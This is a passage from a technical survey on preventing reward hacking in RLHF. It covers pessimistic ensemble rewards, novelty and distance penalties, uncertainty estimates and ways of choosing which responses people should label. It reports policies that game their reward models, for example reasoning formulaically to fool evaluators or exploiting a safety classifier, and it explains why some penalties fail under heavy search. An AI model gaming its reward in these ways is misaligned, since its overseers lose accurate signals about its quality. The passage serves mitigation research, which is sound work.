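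Averaging the evaluators' scores gave a smoother reward than using a single evaluator, but it didn't prevent exploitation. With long training, the reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy collapsed, because the policy had found formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. The evaluators were prompted, not trained on preference labels, and one of them was the model in training. The experiment also used only the mean, so a more cautious way of combining the scores might have done better. Information from outside the ensemble did help. When Rentschler and Roberts gave a single evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the problems, accuracy declined only slightly.

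## Conservative reward learning and requests for new labels

A few correct answers can help a lot, but people can't label everything. An engineer can either lower an unlabeled state's score or pay for a label. Ensembles offer several ways to lower the score, and Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula that contains the mean, the worst case and the variance rule.

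### One formula for caution

The formula starts from a probability distribution p over the reward of a response, such as the scores of an ensemble's members with equal weights. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution Q to make the response look worse, but pays a price of β for each nat of KL divergence from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

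minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)]

The solution resembles the one for the best policy under a KL penalty. Define

Q*(r) = p(r) × e^(−r/β) / Z, where Z is the average of e^(−r/β) under p

Substituting this into the bracket turns it into

β × KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z

The first term is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise, so the minimum is

effective reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

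where E is the average under p.

If β is very large, e^(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, and the formula gives the mean. If β is close to zero, the lowest reward dominates the average. For k equally weighted members, the result is at most β log k above the lowest score, so it approaches the worst case. And if p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then E[e^(−r/β)] equals e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), which makes the effective reward

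μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

Changing two signs gives an optimistic version, β log E[e^(r/β)]. It follows from assuming that a response succeeds with probability proportional to e^(r/β) and conditioning on success. The exponential curves upward, so a response that might be excellent or terrible succeeds more often than one that is certain to be average. Uncertainty therefore raises the effective reward, to μ + σ²/(2β) if r is normally distributed.

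Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 3 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 2.2.

| β | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic reward | 2.32 | 2.78 | 2.98 |
| Pessimistic reward | 2.06 | 0.54 | −0.84 |
| Mean − variance/(2β) | 2.07 | 0.92 | −10.6 |

At β = 0.1, the variance formula gives a score far below any member's. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because the exact formula tends to be too high with few members and is sensitive to a single low score. The variance is also unreliable in small ensembles, with a typical error of about 71% for five members.

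They set β equal to τ, the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, although they say the two need not match. A policy optimized for one member's scores would multiply each response's reference probability by e^(r/τ), up to a constant factor. When β equals τ, the optimistic reward uses the arithmetic mean of these factors across the members, the mean score uses their geometric mean, and the pessimistic reward uses their harmonic mean, which a single small factor can pull down.

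For the five similar lemonade networks, the exact pessimistic reward is highest at ten spoons of sugar for any β, because its slope is a weighted average of the members' slopes, which are all at least 0.8 per spoon. The variance formula with β = 0.1 peaks at eight spoons, but only because a normal distribution gives some probability to networks with much lower slopes than any the engineer trained.

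The derivation doesn't require pessimism. Someone who fully trusted p and wanted the highest expected reward would use the mean. A finite β expresses distrust of p, sometimes for a specific reason. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, study models that estimate whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. The training labels often come from a strong language model's attempts to finish the solution. If a weaker model finishes it instead, the estimates are too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems. Giving each ensemble member an extra weight of e^(−r/β) lowers the estimates, which is known to be the right direction in this case. In the lemonade example, we can't tell from the labels whether ten spoons are overrated or underrated.

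### Penalties without an ensemble

An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring, and its members may give similar scores even when those scores are wrong. Another approach is to measure directly how unusual a response is and subtract a corresponding penalty from its reward.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapt a technique that rewards agents for exploring. They freeze a reward model, take its internal features T(x, y) for a prompt and response, and train a second network P to predict them on typical responses. The prediction error should be small for familiar responses and large for strange ones, so the new score is

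r(x, y) − λ × ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

They trained P on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and tested best-of-N there, on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
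| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the damage from heavy search on GSM8K. On the other two datasets, selecting by the penalty alone, which picks the most typical answer without estimating its quality, worked better than combining it with the reward model. So on those problems, the reward model's scores made selection worse once N was large, and a moderate penalty could only partly offset the harm.

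Typicality alone was also a useful guide to correctness. All three methods start from the same accuracy at N = 1, which on BigBench-Hard can't be much above 17.3%, and the penalty alone reached 22.1% at N = 512. Formatting may be part of the reason. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format, and adding the penalty dropped it to 996th place. On a different problem, adding the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the requested format from 976th place to first. Choosing the most typical response would probably work much less well on tasks where the best response is unusual.

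Accuracy depended on which features P predicted. When P had to predict the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger versions of P roughly halved the prediction error on typical responses, but final accuracy fell from 81.3–82.2% to 78.4–80.2% because the larger versions also predicted the features of strange responses well. Choosing P by its error on typical responses would therefore have produced a worse penalty.

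Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, build the features for the purpose. Their reward model squeezes each response into a short list of numbers s, and training favors lists that predict the preference labels while retaining little else about the text. This is known as an information bottleneck. During reinforcement learning, they subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance

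√((s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m))

where m and C are the mean and covariance of s over the starting model's responses. Dividing by C makes a deviation cost more in directions where ordinary responses hardly vary. Responses that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking lay far from the ordinary ones by this measure, across four language models and fifteen datasets. The pattern did not appear in the features of standard reward models.

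GPT-4 also judged the trained policies. On questions about helpfulness, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with both parts of the method won 66.3% of comparisons and lost 9.6% against one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. Against a policy trained on an ensemble's worst-case score, it won 45.5% and lost 16.7%. Most of this advantage probably came from the new reward model, since the policy trained with both parts won only 28.2% of comparisons and lost 24.2% against one trained without the distance penalty. The penalty helped more on questions about harmlessness, where the policy trained with it won 39.2% and lost 16.3%.

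Both penalties measure distance from what the starting model usually writes, which may not be what people labeled. Dai and colleagues use the preference data instead. Their reward model still predicts the next token and learns which tokens are likely in the labeled responses. If the policy chooses a token that the data do not support, the method sets the estimated future reward to the lowest possible value. Once the policy avoids unsupported tokens, the supported ones keep their ordinary estimates, so the policy can move far from its starting point without a penalty. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the method improves steadily until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

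In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled 30,000 comparisons for proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. With this method, the gold score kept rising at all three sizes, while most alternatives overoptimized, including the worst-case and variance rules with four reward models. Policies trained with the method also did not get worse at KL divergences where policies with an ordinary KL penalty had already started to.

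Checking one token at a time may find no unsupported token even in a list of a hundred items, because one more item is always a plausible continuation. Dai and colleagues also point out that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response, and that their method can't correct preferences the reward model learned wrongly.

### What caution costs

All these penalties lower the scores of good unfamiliar states as well as bad ones. The table shows the results of subtracting several of these penalties from the linear lemonade score of 1 per spoon. The machine's ordinary pours average 1.5 spoons.

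| Penalty | Spoons poured | True reward under A | True reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −4 | 10 |
| 0.9 per spoon from the nearest tasted glass | 10 | −4 | 10 |
| 1.1 per spoon from the nearest tasted glass | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Half the squared distance from the nearest tasted glass | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.1 per spoon from the average pour | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A penalty per spoon changes how much sugar the machine serves only if it exceeds 1, the slope of the linear model. The machine then stops at three spoons, which forgoes 7 units of reward under truth B. The last row shows the danger of measuring the penalty from typical behavior, because the machine now serves less sugar than the tasters are known to like.

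The value of the caution depends on q, the probability of truth A. Pouring ten spoons earns 10 − 14q on average and pouring three earns 3, so stopping at three is better only if q is above one half. More tastings of the same four glasses can't change q. Choosing the penalty is therefore in effect guessing the probability and size of the harm, even if the engineer thinks of it as tuning a setting.

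### When the penalty is wrong

A penalty based on uncertainty works only if large errors come with large uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) explicitly assumes that the expected error is no larger than some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. Its method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but with simulated annotators, so the result doesn't establish that the assumption holds for people's labels. If truth A is correct, the five similar lemonade networks badly violate the assumption, because their scores for ten spoons are far too high but largely agree.

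Language reward models can also give wrong scores with high confidence. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on general preference data and found that their scores disagreed about as much on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text as on ordinary chat. They instead propose a single model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response and measures uncertainty by how much this distribution overlaps with those of other responses. Its uncertainty was noticeably higher on the unfamiliar data. Policies trained with a penalty for this uncertainty improved for longer before getting worse than policies trained with an ordinary reward model.

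However, overlap is a risky measure under optimization. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, it equals e^(−d²/8), where d is the gap between their means. A response that scores 8 points above all the others has an overlap of 0.0003, so the method can rate the most overrated response as the most certain. The penalty would rise only after the policy had produced many such responses, because the method compares each response with recent ones.

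*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts an interval around each score and uses held-out data to set the widths so that the intervals contain the true rating at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This guarantee requires new responses to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Reinforcement learning changes the distribution of responses, so the guarantee no longer holds when the policy starts producing unfamiliar ones. For example, intervals that contain 90% of the ratings for glasses with up to three spoons could miss every rating for glasses with ten.

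An optimizer makes such failures more likely because it maximizes the score minus the penalty, so it tends to select responses with inflated scores or penalties that are too small. Suppose every unfamiliar response is worth 0, the scores have normal errors with a standard deviation of 3, and the engineer subtracts 6, or two standard deviations, from each score. The first row gives the average of the highest penalized score. In the second row, the penalty still averages 6 but varies randomly with a standard deviation of 3.

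| Unfamiliar responses searched | 64 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of exactly 6 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 8.6 |
| Penalty of 6 on average | 3.9 | 7.8 | 14.6 |

If the best familiar response scores 3, the exact penalty usually protects against a search of 64 responses but not against a search of 1,000. The noisy penalty often fails even at 64. Success in a small search is therefore weak evidence that a penalty will work in a larger one.

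In Tien and colleagues' robot experiments, the policy learned to exploit the classifier that was supposed to keep it near the labeled states. Best-of-N is a milder test because it can only choose among responses that the language model already produces. Yu and colleagues did not train a policy against their penalty, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning would find strange responses whose features P happens to predict well.

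### Asking people about unlabeled states

A comparison of ten spoons with three would nearly settle which lemonade truth is correct. The machine could then pour three spoons under truth A and ten under truth B, for an average of 10 − 7q. Compared with the better of the two choices it could make without asking, the answer is worth

7 × the smaller of q and 1 − q

for every glass it serves afterwards, ignoring a tiny chance of a misleading answer. When the two truths are equally likely, this is 3.5 per glass. No penalty can earn it, because no penalty provides information about which truth is correct.

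Choosing which labels to request is difficult. *Active learning* usually means requesting labels where the reward model is most uncertain, and *RewardUQ* lists several methods that do this. Like the penalties, these methods miss errors that all the networks share. All five similar networks give the ten-spoon glass at least a 99.6% chance of beating the three-spoon one, so a rule that looks for disagreement would skip the comparison that matters. Gleave and Irving found that choosing labels by their ensembles' disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, and that the disagreement was only weakly related to the actual error.

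*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) combines uncertainty with other reasons to ask. Its method, ReQueST, learns a simulator of the environment and uses it to invent behavior for a person to label. It searches for four kinds of behavior:

- behavior on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees
- behavior with a high predicted reward, which may be an exploit
- behavior with a low predicted reward, which may be unsafe
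- behavior unlike anything labeled so far

Searching for high predicted rewards would find the ten-spoon glass even if every network is confident about it. In effect, the method runs the optimizer before deployment and shows people what it finds. Continued labeling during training gave Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents similar protection, but only after the agents had carried out the bad behavior.

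The first tests of ReQueST used a simple navigation task and a two-dimensional racing game, with a program standing in for the person. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) tested it with real people in a three-dimensional world where an agent collects objects. The simulator required 160 person-hours of safe exploration, and the reward model required 10 person-hours of feedback, in which people sketched how the reward changed over a clip. The resulting agent was competent, and training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than with an ordinary reinforcement learning method. Most of the remaining unsafe events were mistakes by the people exploring.

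For language models, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which responses experts should rate in order to repair a flawed automatic judge before anyone optimizes against it. The usual practice is to rate typical outputs of the current model, but these rarely include the few that the judge badly overrates. With h for the true reward and r for the repaired score, they prove that the loss from optimizing r instead of h is at most

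(1/(2τ)) × C × Var(h − r)

where the loss includes the KL penalty and the variance is over the responses chosen for rating. The coverage factor C compares each response's probability under any policy that optimization might plausibly produce with its chance of being rated. It is the largest such ratio. If a plausible policy would often give a response that experts would almost never see, C is enormous.

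The "envelope" is the query distribution that minimizes the worst-case value of C. It gives each response the highest probability that any plausible policy assigns to it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In practice, Dandapanthula and colleagues can draw responses from a policy already optimized against the flawed judge and keep the rarer ones more often. In the lemonade example, this would mean tasting what the optimized machine pours. Optimization with τ = 1/5 raises the share of glasses with more than three spoons from 7% to nearly 100%.

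A model with one good output and K bad ones, all of which the judge overrates, illustrates the savings. Each rating corrects only the score of the output rated. If there are 100 bad outputs with a combined probability of 0.1%, about 1,500 ratings of outputs from the envelope correct them all with 95% probability. After 71,000 ratings of typical outputs, there would still be a 95% probability that the optimized policy gives a bad output at least a tenth of the time. A reward model that generalized from one bad output to the rest would need far fewer ratings in either case.

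In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, repairing the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but repairing it with typical outputs did not. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the judge's scores, and Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that engineers usually can't verify this. If the judge is wrong by more than that distance, the envelope may give too little weight to the responses that matter.

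### Labels that nobody can collect

Some states are unsafe to visit even once. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the examples of driving a robot into a ditch and sending an embarrassing email to one's boss. Simulating the ditch avoids the damage, but the simulator has to include ditches. A simulator that learns only from safe exploration must extrapolate to the hazards, so people may end up labeling scenes that are blurred, impossible or harmless-looking. An email is easier to judge because the labeler can read the actual text before anyone sends it.

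Labels can also be unavailable for ordinary reasons. A physician has time to review only so many clinical notes. People may be unable to tell whether a long proof or a large program is correct, or a decision's effects may take years to appear. Even new labels go out of date as the policy changes. The usual remedy is to alternate between labeling and training, but Dandapanthula and colleagues note that each round requires more labels and another training run.

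In these cases, a penalty may be the only protection, and the size of the possible harm matters more than the most likely outcome. If ten spoons of sugar earned −400 under truth A instead of −4, pouring them would be worthwhile only if the probability of truth A were below 1.7%. An engineer who could not run the tasting would have good reason to stop at three spoons, even if they believed that people probably prefer ten.
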